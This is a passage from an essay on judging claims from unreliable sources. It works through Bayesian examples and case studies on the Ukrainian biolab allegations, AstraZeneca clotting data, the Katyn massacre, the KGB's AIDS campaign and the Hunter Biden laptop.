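The broadcaster's choice can also be independent if it spoke first. Suppose it announced in March that the reservoir was poisoned, before anyone had taken a sample, and the residents tested the water in April. The announcement can't have been a reaction to their report, so a reader who knows the broadcaster to be a fabricator should lower their estimate that the reservoir is poisoned from 30% to 12.5% in March, then raise it to 74% in April. The dates on the posts may therefore matter more than the broadcaster's record. The choice can also be partly independent. A broadcaster with an informant at the water company might read the report,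 ask the informant about it and then decide whether to run the story, so its decision would partly reflect what the informant knows.

### What an unreliable source is

When there is no report to read, the reader has only the broadcaster's word, and the answer depends on what she means by calling it unreliable. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models from philosophy. In the model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which asserts the claim with some fixed probability *a* whether or not it is true. Write *h* for the reader's belief in the claim and *r* for her belief that the source is reliable. After the source asserts the claim, her belief in it becomes

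h′ = h[r + (1 − r)a] / (h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a)

With *h* at 30%, *r* at 20% and *a* at one half, the reader's belief in the claim rises to 39%. Her belief that the source is reliable falls from 20% to 13%, because a reliable source was unlikely to assert something so improbable. She is right to make both changes. If she is certain that the source is a randomiser, *r* is 0 and her belief in the claim stays at 30%, the lowest it can go in this model.

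The other model, by Erik Olsson, also allows for systematic liars. A source's reliability can range from always right to always wrong, and its assertion has a likelihood ratio of M / (1 − M), where M is the reader's average estimate of that reliability. An M of 0.25 gives 1/3, the fabricator's ratio. However, a reader using this model may mistake a careless source for a lying one. Merdes and colleagues note that if systematic liars are rare, leaving them out of the model may make people's beliefs more accurate.

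Olsson's model also treats repeated reports from one source as independent, which keeps the computation manageable in large simulations. In the reservoir case, this would give a badly wrong answer. With M held at 0.25, three posts from the broadcaster's fake accounts would each divide the odds by three, and a reader who had reached 90% from the laboratory result would drop to 24%, even though the posts all come from one office and add nothing to the report. Agreement between witnesses who really are independent can count as evidence. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses how several of them agreeing on an implausible report can inspire more confidence than if they had agreed on a plausible one. If five neighbours who have never met each mention a smell of pear drops, it is hard to see how they could all have guessed that detail.

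### When the source matters again

Screening off requires the evidence itself. If the newcomer can't find the laboratory report and has only the broadcaster's screenshot of it, she is relying on the broadcaster's word that the report exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the screenshot is a forgery, and that a forger would show a positive result in any case. The likelihood ratio is then

(0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1) ≈ 6

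and her belief reaches 72% instead of 90%. A phone call to the laboratory could restore the rest. A reader who has the genuine report but can't make sense of it is in a similar position, because she needs somebody to interpret it for her. That person doesn't have to be the broadcaster.

The broadcaster's record also matters if the broadcaster produced the evidence. If its own crew filled the sample bottle, an honest laboratory can show that the bottle contains solvent, but not that the water came from the reservoir.

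Finally, an amplifier can choose which evidence to show. Filtered evidence is evidence, possibly all true, that someone has selected because it favours one conclusion. Suppose the reservoir is clean this time, and the water company tests 200 taps with the method above, which wrongly reports solvent in 4% of clean samples. About eight taps test positive by chance. The broadcaster publishes three of those positive reports unaltered. The reports are genuine, but viewers wrongly conclude that the town's water contains solvent.

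A viewer who sees the three positive reports should ask how likely the broadcaster was to have three to show. In a contaminated town it would almost certainly have them, and in a clean town with 200 tests it would have them about 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.01, and the reports are almost no evidence of contamination. If she treats them as a random sample instead, she will multiply 20 × 20 × 20 and get a ratio of 8,000, which would be correct if the company had tested only three taps. The reports are accurate, so doubting them won't help her, and she needs the results of the other 197 tests.

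Honest people also select evidence. Residents might send in water only from the taps that smell, for example, and a careful reader would want to know that.

### A claim and the conclusion people draw from it

Filtering works because viewers infer a larger claim from what they are shown. The broadcaster's segment moved from solvent in the water to a government that poisons its own people. The laboratory result makes the larger claim more likely, because poisoned water must be contaminated, but still unlikely. Suppose one contamination in 100 is deliberate. The test raised the probability of contamination from 30% to 90%, so the probability of deliberate poisoning rose from 0.3% to 0.9%. To raise it much further, the broadcaster would need evidence that is more probable if someone poisoned the water than if a factory leaked, and the laboratory's figures would be the same in either case.

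Accepting the claim therefore commits a reader to very little about the conclusion. Two real disputes show how easily people run the two together.

### American money and Ukrainian laboratories

The United States has paid for laboratories in Ukraine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine*, the American programme began as an effort to dismantle the vast biological weapons complex that the Soviet Union left behind. The programme also helps partner countries secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. The Department of War's 2022 *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* reports American support for 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites over two decades, and that Ukraine owns and operates its laboratories. It also reports that until 2014 Russia helped govern an international centre that ran similar projects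 in other former Soviet countries, and that Russia repeatedly approved those projects.

In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Russian spokesperson said that Ukraine had been hurriedly destroying traces of a Pentagon-funded military biological programme. That October, a senior UN disarmament official told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate (UN News, *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine*, 2022). The UN's statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an organisation that can't inspect laboratories could easily miss a secret programme.

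Russia's own failure to prove the allegation is stronger evidence against it. Russia called three Security Council meetings and a formal consultation in Geneva, so it had strong reason to produce its best evidence. Its troops also occupied Kherson, the site of one of the laboratories, for most of 2022. The claim that traces were destroyed would explain why Russia found none, but it would be just as likely to find none if there had never been any.

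On June 12, 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, revived the subject with a press release from her office (ODNI), *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). The release announced evidence of US funding for more than 120 biolabs in over 30 countries and accused "powerful people" of falsely claiming that the labs did not exist. For Ukraine, that accusation is hard to reconcile with a fact sheet the Pentagon had published four years earlier.

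ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026) list four Ukrainian laboratories that cost between $1.7 million and $3.5 million each, and a repository of pathogens that includes anthrax, plague and Ebola. The slides confirm who paid and suggest which pathogens were stored, but they are little evidence of weapons work. DisinfoWatch, a project that tracks disinformation, points out that public-health and veterinary laboratories routinely keep such pathogens for diagnosis and vaccine research. Another slide records that the US paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genome of a dangerous bird flu. Studying a genome doesn't require changing it, so this doesn't establish "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more infectious or more harmful.

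Some of the slides may not be American evidence. According to Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, the last two come directly from a Russian disinformation briefing, and none of the material is from a finished intelligence product. DisinfoWatch finds only that one slide may reuse a graphic that Russia submitted to the Security Council in 2022. If either is right, a reader who counts those slides as American confirmation of Russia's allegation is counting Russia's material twice.

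Two articles from the Russian state outlet Sputnik illustrate the step from claim to conclusion. *US Intel Warned US-Funded Biolab in Ukraine Likely Housed Dangerous Pathogens* (2026), published on the day of the release, relayed Gabbard's statement more or less accurately. A day later, *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026) quoted an activist on "Ukrainian bioweapons labs" run by the US military, and presented Gabbard as having confirmed everything that Russian troops had alleged. A reader who automatically believed or disbelieved both articles because they came from Sputnik would have been misled about one of them.

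Others took the same step. In August, FDD's *China-Linked Social Media Network Seeks To Shift COVID Responsibility* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, described at least 50 coordinated accounts and channels that used figures from Gabbard's release to allege a "paramilitary biological network". The network of accounts attracted little visible engagement. In October, more than four years after the first accusation, a Russian foreign ministry official still claimed only that the laboratories could have been developing components of biological weapons. He was speaking to a UN General Assembly committee, according to Life.ru's *МИД России потребовал от США объяснить деятельность биолабораторий на Украине* (2026).

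The Washington Post's *‘U.S. bioweapons labs in Ukraine’ claim is Russian disinformation* says that Russian disinformation often begins with "a speck of fact". The facts behind this story are more substantial, covering 46 sites and two decades of funding, which may be partly why it has lasted. There is still no credible public evidence for the alleged weapons programme.

### Clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

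In the Ukrainian case, the truth had been public for years. But the authorities were still working out the truth about the AstraZeneca vaccine while Russian state media were running scare stories about Western vaccines. The Russian government had its own vaccine to promote.

In March 2021 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, reviewed 469 reports of blood clots in vaccinated people. Its *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reported fewer clots than would be expected in the general population and concluded that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk. But the agency remained concerned about some rare cases in younger patients, who had clots together with low blood platelets. Both findings could be true because ordinary clots are common, so a few dozen cases of a very unusual kind can be a serious warning and still barely change the total. Anyone who used the finding about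 overall risk to dismiss "the clotting scare" would have been wrong within three weeks.

In April the agency's safety committee reviewed 62 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain and 24 in veins of the abdomen. Eighteen of the 86 were fatal. According to the NHS's summary of the review, *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine*, around 25 million people had received the vaccine in the countries that supplied most of the reports, which makes about 3.4 cases per million. *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 6-9 April 2021* records the committee's conclusion that the clots should be listed as very rare side effects. The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update VAXZEVRIA* (2021) defines "very rare" as fewer than 1 person in 10,000, or 100 per million, which is far above any rate counted by then.

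British figures rose for months. By March 24 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, had 30 reports from 18.1 million doses, or 1.7 per million, according to the NHS's *MHRA reports latest Yellow Card reporting data on blood clots*. Four weeks later it had 209, or 9.3 per million, according to the NHS's *MHRA reports latest Yellow Card reporting data for coronavirus vaccines*. The MHRA's *FOI release*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, put the rate at 13.0 per million by May 19 and found more cases per dose in younger adults than in older ones. Another *FOI release* counted 390 cases and 71 deaths by June 9, with 14.8 cases per million first or unknown doses, or about 1 in 68,000.

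The reported rate had grown almost ninefold in 11 weeks. Such counts depend on reports from doctors and patients, so a likely reason for the rise is that doctors had learned to recognise the condition, though more cases may also have occurred among the people vaccinated later. An answer that treated the March rate as settled would have given a figure that was far too low. i-Base's *EMA review of Oxford/AZ vaccine and rare blood clots* also describes a plausible mechanism, an immune response like one that doctors already knew from some patients treated with heparin, a blood thinner.

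The case reports came from European safety databases, not Russian television, so anyone who had read the committee's findings could ignore who else was talking about clots. The findings supported the claim that the vaccine could cause this disorder, but not the conclusion that people were safer without it, since the agency judged that its benefits still outweighed the risks. A broadcaster that reported the 18 deaths and left out the 25 million vaccinated people would have been filtering true evidence, and so would someone who left out the higher rate in younger adults to reassure them. The MHRA advised taking that higher rate into account when deciding how to use the vaccine.

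### What a reader owes a true claim

Readers should believe a true claim as far as its evidence supports it, even if other people misuse it. But repeating the claim without context can mislead. If someone asks about the Ukrainian laboratories and hears only that America paid for buildings full of anthrax and plague, the answer is accurate, but many people will assume the laboratories make weapons. A speaker who can foresee that should add what the campaign leaves out, which is what the laboratories are for and that no public evidence shows weapons work.

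Some would go further and avoid confirming the claim at all, reasonably worrying that the campaign could quote any answer that says "yes, the laboratories exist." FDD's brief argues that US officials should have foreseen how China and Russia would use Gabbard's release. Even so, it recommends that agencies watch for and expose campaigns that exploit disclosures, which leaves the facts available to everyone.

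A denial can be quoted too, and it looks worse once people find the fact sheet. In a March 2022 video, Gabbard said that there were 25 to 30 US-funded biolabs in Ukraine researching dangerous pathogens. According to Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026), she hinted at gain-of-function work but did not claim outright that the laboratories were making weapons. Her figure was lower than the Pentagon's. Russian propagandists promoted the video as support for their own allegation, and Senator Mitt Romney accused her of "parroting false Russian propaganda" and of "treasonous lies", without saying which part was false.

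Four years later, her office could complain that people who mentioned the laboratories had been called traitors. Macias (2026), writing for Fox News, reports that supporters argued critics had unfairly dismissed legitimate questions about the laboratories' activities and oversight. They have a point about replies like Romney's, though US officials had acknowledged the research facilities and denied only that they were American weapons laboratories. Her office would have had less to complain about if such replies had acknowledged the funding and disputed only the claim about weapons.

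Refusing to confirm the vaccine claim could also have done physical harm. The European agency told people to seek urgent medical attention if they had symptoms such as a severe, persistent headache, blurred vision or leg swelling within two weeks of a dose. Someone who had learned to dismiss the clotting story as Russian propaganda would have had less reason to see a doctor about these symptoms.

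## Three disputed stories: Katyn, the origin of AIDS and the Hunter Biden laptop

Few people will work out a likelihood ratio before deciding whether to believe a news story. A simpler rule is to disbelieve whatever a certain kind of actor promotes. People can apply it in a second, and a developer could easily build it into an AI system. Three past disputes are useful tests of the rule because later evidence settled the main facts in each.

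In 1943 Nazi Germany accused the Soviet Union of massacring Polish prisoners. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, accused the US Army of creating AIDS. In 2020 Donald Trump's lawyer gave a newspaper emails that reportedly came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Anyone following the rule would have rejected all three stories. They would have been right about AIDS, but the massacre was real, and so were thousands of the emails. These cases can't show how often the rule works, since people soon forget the ordinary falsehoods that such actors spread, but they do show what a careful person could have known at the time.

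### Katyn: a real massacre in Nazi propaganda

In April 1943, German radio announced the discovery of mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest near Smolensk, in western Russia, and said the Soviets had shot them. Few governments have deserved less trust than Germany's, which was itself murdering Jews and Poles in enormous numbers and stood to gain if its enemies quarrelled over the graves. Warnock (1943), an Irish diplomat in Berlin, reported that the official campaign also blamed "Jewish Bolsheviks" for the killings, which was a lie.

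The Soviet government soon replied that the Germans had shot the officers. Both sides agreed that the Red Army had captured these men in 1939. Soviet forces held the forest until the Germans overran it in July 1941, so the Soviets were guilty if the men died in the spring of 1940, and the Germans were guilty if they died in the autumn of 1941.

Allied leaders mostly responded to the source of the story. Churchill told Stalin that the Poles' charges seemed to "countenance atrocious Nazi propaganda", according to a Foreign Office telegram relaying the message to Washington. He added, about restoring relations between Poland and the Soviet Union, that what Hitler "hates most is wise for us to do". That may be good strategic advice, but Hitler's feelings were not evidence of when the officers had died. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden, speaking in the House of Commons, deplored the cynicism that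 let Nazi murderers "make use of a story of mass murder" (Hansard, 1943). The Nazis were using the story, but they would have done so whether it was true or false.

These statements are poor evidence of what the speakers believed, because Britain and America needed the Red Army. Maisky (1943), the Soviet ambassador in London, reported that Churchill saw a need to "subdue" the Poles and had given his information minister directives about the press. Roosevelt may have applied the rule sincerely. In 1944 a special emissary, George Earle, used secret documents and photographs to try to persuade him that the Soviets were guilty. According to Earle's later account in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Katyn Forest Massacre* (1952), Roosevelt answered that "this is entirely German propaganda and a German plot".

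### What Owen O'Malley could know in May 1943

On May 24, 1943, Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, sent Eden a long dispatch about the evidence. He began by admitting that nobody in London knew for certain who had killed the officers. But he had plenty of evidence, and most of it had not come from the Germans.

The prisoners' letters were the best evidence. Until the end of March 1940, officers in three Soviet camps, Kozielsk, Starobielsk and Ostashkov, wrote home often. Families received nothing sent after that, except from about 400 men whom the Soviets had moved to another camp. If the rest were still alive when the Germans arrived in July 1941, none of them had got word to their families for more than a year. Relatives in Poland, Polish officers in the Middle East and the Polish Red Cross supplied this information.

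The Polish government had also been looking for the men since October 1941, because it needed officers for an army it was raising in Russia. It gave the Soviets one list of 3,845 names and another of 800. Soviet officials replied at various times that they had released the men, that they had no information, or that "perhaps they are already in Germany". O'Malley found these answers incredible, because the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, was notorious for carefully recording people's movements.

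Soviet explanations after the German broadcast were no better. Moscow first suggested that the Germans were passing off skeletons from a nearby archaeological dig as the officers' remains. Ten days later it said that the Germans had captured and murdered the officers in 1941. When it became clear that some bodies were well preserved, it said that the murders had taken place shortly before the broadcast. O'Malley thought that only a government with something to hide would change its story like this.

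His one bad argument was that the German army rarely murdered prisoners of war. More than two million Soviet prisoners had already died in German captivity, many of them shot or deliberately starved. His case is still sound without that argument.

O'Malley then turned to the evidence from the graves. Two Polish groups and an international commission of forensic experts had visited them, but under German control, and their findings had reached London through German broadcasts. He wrote that such evidence "would normally be highly suspect", but he used it because he judged that the broadcasts probably reported the findings accurately and that at least some of the identifications were sound.

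The evidence from the graves matched the evidence from the letters. According to the experts' report, which O'Malley attached, the latest document on the bodies was a Russian newspaper of April 22, 1940. The Germans could have removed later papers, as the Soviets afterwards claimed. But thousands of men in Soviet camps had also stopped writing home in the spring of 1940, and the Germans couldn't have caused that.

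O'Malley also considered why the Germans first heard of the graves in the autumn of 1942 but did not announce them until the following April. He reasoned that the ground around Smolensk freezes so hard in winter that nobody could have dug up the bodies without destroying them. So although the delay looks like a propagandist's timing, it fitted a genuine discovery as well as a staged one.

The killers had planted young conifers on the graves. O'Malley argued that an army advancing quickly and expecting an early victory would hardly have bothered. He also suggested that a competent botanist could examine one of the trees and establish whether it was last transplanted in May 1940 or after July 1941, which would not have required trusting either government.

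He was inclined to believe that the Soviets had done it, and thought that most of his colleagues were "more than half convinced". He wrote that Britain had "used the good name of England like the murderers used the little conifers". He accepted that the alliance came first and didn't ask for a change of policy, but he wanted officials to be honest with themselves about what they were doing.

### The congressional inquiry and the Soviet admission

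The US House of Representatives set up a committee on Katyn in 1951. By then the Soviet Union was an enemy, but many people still thought the German account was a lie. Time wrote in July 1952 that all Communists and many non-Communists had dismissed it as Nazi propaganda. The committee's seven members had motives of their own, since they all represented districts with large Polish-American populations, according to East Carolina University's *Congress Investigates the Katyn Forest Massacre* (2015). Anyone who discounts claims by motive should have discounted the committee's claims too, so its evidence also needs checking piece by piece.

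Some of the evidence was weak. The committee's interim report to the U.S. House of Representatives, also titled *The Katyn Forest Massacre*, includes a former prisoner's recollection that Stalin's son had admitted the killings to him in a German camp. It also includes a defector's story that the head of the Soviet investigation had privately called his own report false. Neither man who supposedly confessed could be questioned, and both witnesses had reason to dislike Moscow.

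The medical testimony was much better. Five of the experts who had examined the bodies for the Germans testified before the committee, when Germany no longer had any power over them. All five said they had worked freely, and they stood by the finding that the men had died by the spring of 1940. Two of their colleagues had since cast doubt on it in radio talks, but both lived in communist countries.

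The Soviet report of 1944 further weakened the Soviet case. None of its witnesses dated the killings later than September 1941. Temperatures around Smolensk that August and September were between 65 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit (18 to 24 °C), but many of the dead wore overcoats and scarves. One witness described a conversation in March 1943 about work that a man had done in April 1943. The committee could notice these problems without trusting any German.

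The killers' use of German-made pistol cartridges was only weak evidence of German guilt, because the Soviet army could have used them too. The head of the firm that made them testified that it had exported this ammunition to Eastern Europe, and the committee found that Russia had received German-made cartridges before the war.

Józef Mackiewicz, a Polish writer whom the underground resistance had sent to the graves in 1943, told the committee why this lie would have been risky for Germany. Thousands of families in Poland had relatives in the camps, and most of these families hated the Germans. If the men had been alive in 1941, many families would have had letters to prove it. Goebbels had a true story that damaged his enemy, and good reason to prefer it to a lie that those families could expose.

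Germany claimed that the graves held 11,000 bodies, and so did the Soviets when they retook the area, but the Polish Red Cross exhumed 4,143. The German accusation was right about the killers, badly exaggerated about the number at this site, and false about "Jewish Bolsheviks".

American officials had access to much of this earlier. In May 1943 the Germans took Colonel John Van Vliet, an American prisoner of war, to see the graves, expecting him to support their claims. He refused to commit himself while he was their prisoner. After he was freed in 1945, he reported to army intelligence in Washington that he was convinced the Soviets were guilty. General Clayton Bissell classified the report as top secret, and the only copy disappeared. The committee believed that someone in army intelligence had removed or destroyed it.

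The committee unanimously blamed the NKVD. The Soviet government admitted the NKVD's responsibility in April 1990, and in 1992 Russia released the order of March 5, 1940, in which Stalin and other Politburo members approved the executions. A Soviet memorandum from 1959 put the total at 21,857 dead, including prisoners shot at other sites. The committee got some details wrong. For example, it reported testimony that the men from Ostashkov had drowned on barges in the White Sea, but the NKVD had shot them in the city of Kalinin.

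### AIDS: a planted letter and a scientific brochure

The rule worked much better against the KGB. On July 17, 1983, the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, a known front for KGB disinformation, published a front-page letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The writer claimed that the germ causing AIDS came from Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland, and that similar work in Pakistan could bring the disease to India. Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* uses the archives of the Bulgarian secret service to trace what happened next.

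The letter attracted little attention, and the KGB waited two years before trying again, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023). On September 7, 1985, the KGB sent a telegram asking its Bulgarian allies for help. The stated goal was to convince people abroad that AIDS was the result of American experiments with a biological weapon that had "spun out of control". The telegram is unusually direct evidence of a campaign's purpose, but it was secret, so readers at the time couldn't use it.

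The telegram also cited "facts" in the Indian press about the Pentagon's involvement. These came from the *Patriot* letter, so the KGB was citing its own planted claim as independent confirmation. A reader who found the story in both an Indian and a Soviet newspaper might have counted two sources when there was only one.

In 1986 the campaign gained a study that looked scientific, *AIDS: Its Nature and Origin*, by the East German biologist Jakob Segal and his wife Lilli. A brochure containing it circulated at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, Zimbabwe, under the title *AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA*. Segal theorized that scientists at Fort Detrick had made the virus in the late 1970s by splicing together parts of a sheep virus and a human virus, and had tested it on prisoners.

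Segal may have believed this, and he always said he had begun the work on his own initiative. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had registered him or his wife, or both, as contacts, and an officer hinted to Bulgarian colleagues that his department had helped to copy and distribute the brochure. But 90% of the relevant department's files disappeared in 1989 and 1990, so historians can't tell how far the Stasi influenced the research. Even if Segal was sincere, he had no evidence that anyone had made the virus.

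Readers of the *Patriot* letter had only an anonymous writer's word for its claims, so the writer's honesty mattered a great deal. Knowing that the KGB was behind the letter would have been an excellent reason to believe it less. But a source discount helps only people who can identify the source, and most readers didn't know the KGB was involved because it had hidden its role. The delegates in Harare had a brochure by a real biologist, with no year or place of publication on it.

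They could have asked for evidence instead, and some was already available. In 1986, the year of the brochure, researchers reported antibodies to the virus in blood drawn in 1959 in Kinshasa, in today's Democratic Republic of the Congo. Early antibody tests sometimes gave false positives on stored blood, so this wasn't conclusive, but in 1998 researchers confirmed the infection by recovering fragments of the virus from the sample. The sample predates gene splicing, which was invented in the 1970s. Gizmodo's *The KGB Conspiracy That Attributed AIDS to the CIA* describes how one promoter of the theory accused people who found early cases outside the United States of lying.

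Geneticists later dated the virus more directly. HIV makes copying errors as it multiplies, and these accumulate at a fairly steady rate. Suppose two samples from the same year differ at 20% of the positions in a gene, and each line of descent changes at 0.2% of positions a year. Both lines have been changing since they separated, so the difference between them grows by 0.4 percentage points a year. Their common ancestor therefore lived about 20 / 0.4 = 50 years before the samples were taken. Real studies use many more samples and correct for positions that have changed more than once.

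In 2008 the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey and colleagues used old and recent samples, including one from a Kinshasa patient in 1960, to date the ancestor of the main pandemic group of HIV to about 1908, with a likely range of 1884 to 1924. Gene splicing was invented nearly half a century after the end of that range. The virus's closest known relatives infect chimpanzees in Cameroon, which explains its origin without a laboratory. Scientists can check all of this from published gene sequences without relying on the Pentagon.

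Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role in 1992, but the story kept circulating after the campaign ended. The French edition of Sputnik cited Segal's theory in 2018, and FDD's August 2026 brief traced the claim that COVID-19 began at Fort Detrick back to the same campaign. Research in the United States and South Africa has linked belief in AIDS conspiracies with risky sex and with people not taking their treatment, according to a book that the Wilson Center's historians quote. The research shows only a correlation, and the KGB didn't invent every such theory, since others were circulating by 1983. But if these beliefs caused even some of that behavior, repeating the claim led to deaths.

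### The laptop: what people could check in October 2020

The laptop dispute is harder because people used one name for several claims. On October 14, 2020, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden had reportedly left at a repair shop in Delaware. The election was less than three weeks away, and his father Joe was the Democratic candidate. According to Snopes' *How Did Hunter Biden’s Laptop Allegedly Go from a Repair Shop* (2020), the Post said it had a "smoking gun" proving that Joe Biden had met a Ukrainian energy executive. The Post had received the material from Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer.

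Other reporters couldn't examine the files. Giuliani and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, rebuffed or ignored The Washington Post's requests for a copy before the election, Fox News later reported. This was a better reason for doubt than Giuliani's politics, because someone with genuine files can usually win over sceptics by letting them look. Even if every email was authentic, the public saw only the ones Giuliani's side had chosen to release.

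A security expert did check one email before the election. In April 2015, an adviser to Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company on whose board Hunter Biden sat, had written to thank him for "giving an opportunity to meet your father". The expert received a copy with its metadata, the technical information attached to a message, and called the email "absolutely verified beyond a shadow of a doubt", according to Washington Examiner's *Forensic analysis of Hunter Biden laptop by ex-FBI agent finds ‘no evidence’*. So an expert with a complete copy could test at least one important message without trusting Giuliani.

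Within hours, Facebook limited the article's distribution until fact-checkers could review it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook, Twitter try to contain Hunter Biden report amid disinformation crackdown* (2020). Twitter stopped users from sharing it, citing a policy on hacked material and objecting to personal information in the articles. Neither of Twitter's reasons depended on whether the emails were real, and a policy against hacked material applies most clearly when the material is authentic.

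Two days later, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that "straight blocking of URLs was wrong" and that the company should aim to add context (Fortune, 2020). Twitter began allowing links to the story that day, but the newspaper could not post from its own account until October 30 (Axios, *Twitter unlocks New York Post's account*, 2020).

Zuckerberg (2024), the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote in a letter to Congress that before the 2020 election, the FBI had warned of a possible Russian operation about the Biden family and Burisma. When a story on that subject appeared, Facebook demoted it while waiting for fact-checkers. Zuckerberg wrote that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that "we shouldn't have demoted the story". Meta no longer demotes stories in the United States while it waits for a fact-check. The FBI's warning described a kind of story that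 Russia might spread, but it couldn't show whether a particular story of that kind was false. The FBI itself had held the laptop since December 2019.

### What the 51 former officials wrote

Fifty-one former intelligence officials signed an open letter on October 19, and nine more supported it without giving their names. Clapper, Hayden, Panetta and colleagues (2020) wrote in the letter, *Public Statement on the Hunter Biden Emails*, that the arrival of the emails "has all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They were "deeply suspicious that the Russian government played a significant role in this case".

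They also wrote that "we do not know if the emails" were "genuine or not" and that "we do not have evidence of Russian involvement". They did not call the emails fake in the letter. The signatories included "the dumping of accurate information" among Russia's usual methods, which Russia had done with hacked emails in 2016. So by their own account, every email could have been real even if Russia was behind the release.

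They suspected Russia partly because the release suited Moscow, which wanted to hurt Biden and help Trump. But it suited Trump's campaign just as well, and Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, would presumably have published genuine emails in October without Russian encouragement. They also pointed to reports that Russian hackers had broken into Burisma. That might explain how Russia got emails, but stolen emails are usually real. Their best evidence was that a Ukrainian politician whom the US had sanctioned as a Russian agent had given Giuliani material about Burisma and Hunter Biden. This made Giuliani a risky source, but it didn't connect Russia with the files from the repair shop.

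Many readers got a stronger claim than the signatories had made. Politico headlined its report "Hunter Biden story is Russian disinfo, dozens of former intel officials say", which left out both admissions. CBS News' *Copy of what's believed to be Hunter Biden's laptop data* reports that Joe Biden called the story disinformation and a "Russian plant". On the day of the letter, John Ratcliffe, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, said that no intelligence supported the claim of a Russian campaign. Ratcliffe served one of the candidates, so his statement also needed checking, but he was in a position to know what intelligence existed.

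The signatories have defended themselves mainly by pointing to the text. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, said in 2023 that they had only raised a warning and that Politico had distorted it. Fox News reported that signatories still stood by the letter in June 2024. They have a fair point about the headline. They also had good reason to be cautious about Giuliani, and The Washington Post's *The forgotten — and ignored — context for the emergence of the Hunter Biden* (2022) argued that suspicion of the story's origins had still not been fully resolved.

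Still, the signatories were experienced enough to expect that voters would remember "Russian information operation" and forget the admission that followed. Republicans in Congress go further. The title of a report from the House Intelligence Committee's *The Intelligence Community 51* inquiry accuses CIA contractors of colluding with the Biden campaign to mislead voters. This accusation comes from the signatories' political opponents and concerns the signatories' motives. Like the Russian theory, it has no bearing on whether the emails were authentic.

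### What the forensic tests established

The first large public test came in March 2022. The Washington Post had obtained a portable drive from a conservative researcher who used to work for Bannon. It asked two security experts, Matt Green and Jake Williams, to examine the drive independently of each other.

Their best tool was the cryptographic signature. When a company such as Google sends an email, its server can attach a code calculated from the message with a secret key. Anyone can check the code against a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the signed text. The result is the same even if the person who hands over the email is a liar or a campaign operative.

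The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that the experts verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails, or about 17%, by checking cryptographic signatures in their headers. They couldn't reach a firm conclusion about most of the rest. A missing signature doesn't show that an email is fake, since many messages never had one. Neither expert found clear evidence of tampering, but people had handled the drive so carelessly that some of the files needed to detect it were unusable. The newspaper confirmed some other emails through outside sources, such as Swedish government records about an office that Hunter Biden had rented.

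In November 2022, CBS News commissioned a test of a different copy, which the repair shop owner's lawyer described as an exact copy of the data the FBI had received. Two investigators examined more than 120,000 emails and about 30,000 text messages. They found no sign of tampering and no new files from after April 2019, when the laptop reached the shop. This result is clearer but depends partly on the lawyer's description. It doesn't cover the versions political operatives circulated later, some of which appeared to contain added data.

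The best evidence came from Hunter Biden's iCloud account, which neither Giuliani nor the shop owner controlled. In August 2019, before the FBI had the laptop, investigators obtained a warrant for the account, where Apple stored backups of his devices. Prosecutors later described what they took from the laptop as "largely duplicative" of the iCloud material, according to CNN. Someone who planted files on the laptop at the shop would have had to get them into Apple's backups as well.

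### How prosecutors used the laptop, and what it left unproven

In June 2024, prosecutors used the laptop at Hunter Biden's trial for buying a gun while addicted to drugs. Cohen and Lybrand, in *Special counsel plans to use infamous Hunter Biden laptop as evidence*, report that prosecutors relied on data an FBI specialist had extracted in 2019, not the files the shop owner released or news outlets obtained "after who-knows-what was added". His lawyers had argued before the trial that someone might have altered the data. At the trial, his lead lawyer did not object to the laptop as an exhibit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hunter Biden’s silver laptop shown to courtroom during gun trial* (2024).

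An FBI agent, Erika Jensen, testified that the laptop's serial number matched the one registered to Hunter Biden's iCloud account and that she had seen no evidence of tampering. But when asked whether she had done an analysis to find out if anyone had added or changed files before the FBI received the laptop, she answered, "I did not," according to the trial transcript in emptywheel's *Special Agent Erika Jensen Did Not Look, and Did Not Find, Evidence* (2024). Her testimony links the laptop to Biden, but it adds little to the forensic evidence about the files. Some commentators wrongly took it to mean that the FBI had authenticated every one.

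The jury found Hunter Biden guilty of three felonies on June 11, according to the Department of Justice's *Special Counsel David C. Weiss* page. The verdict concerned drugs and a gun. The story mattered in an election because of the allegation that Joe Biden had taken part in corrupt foreign deals, which prosecutors did not address.

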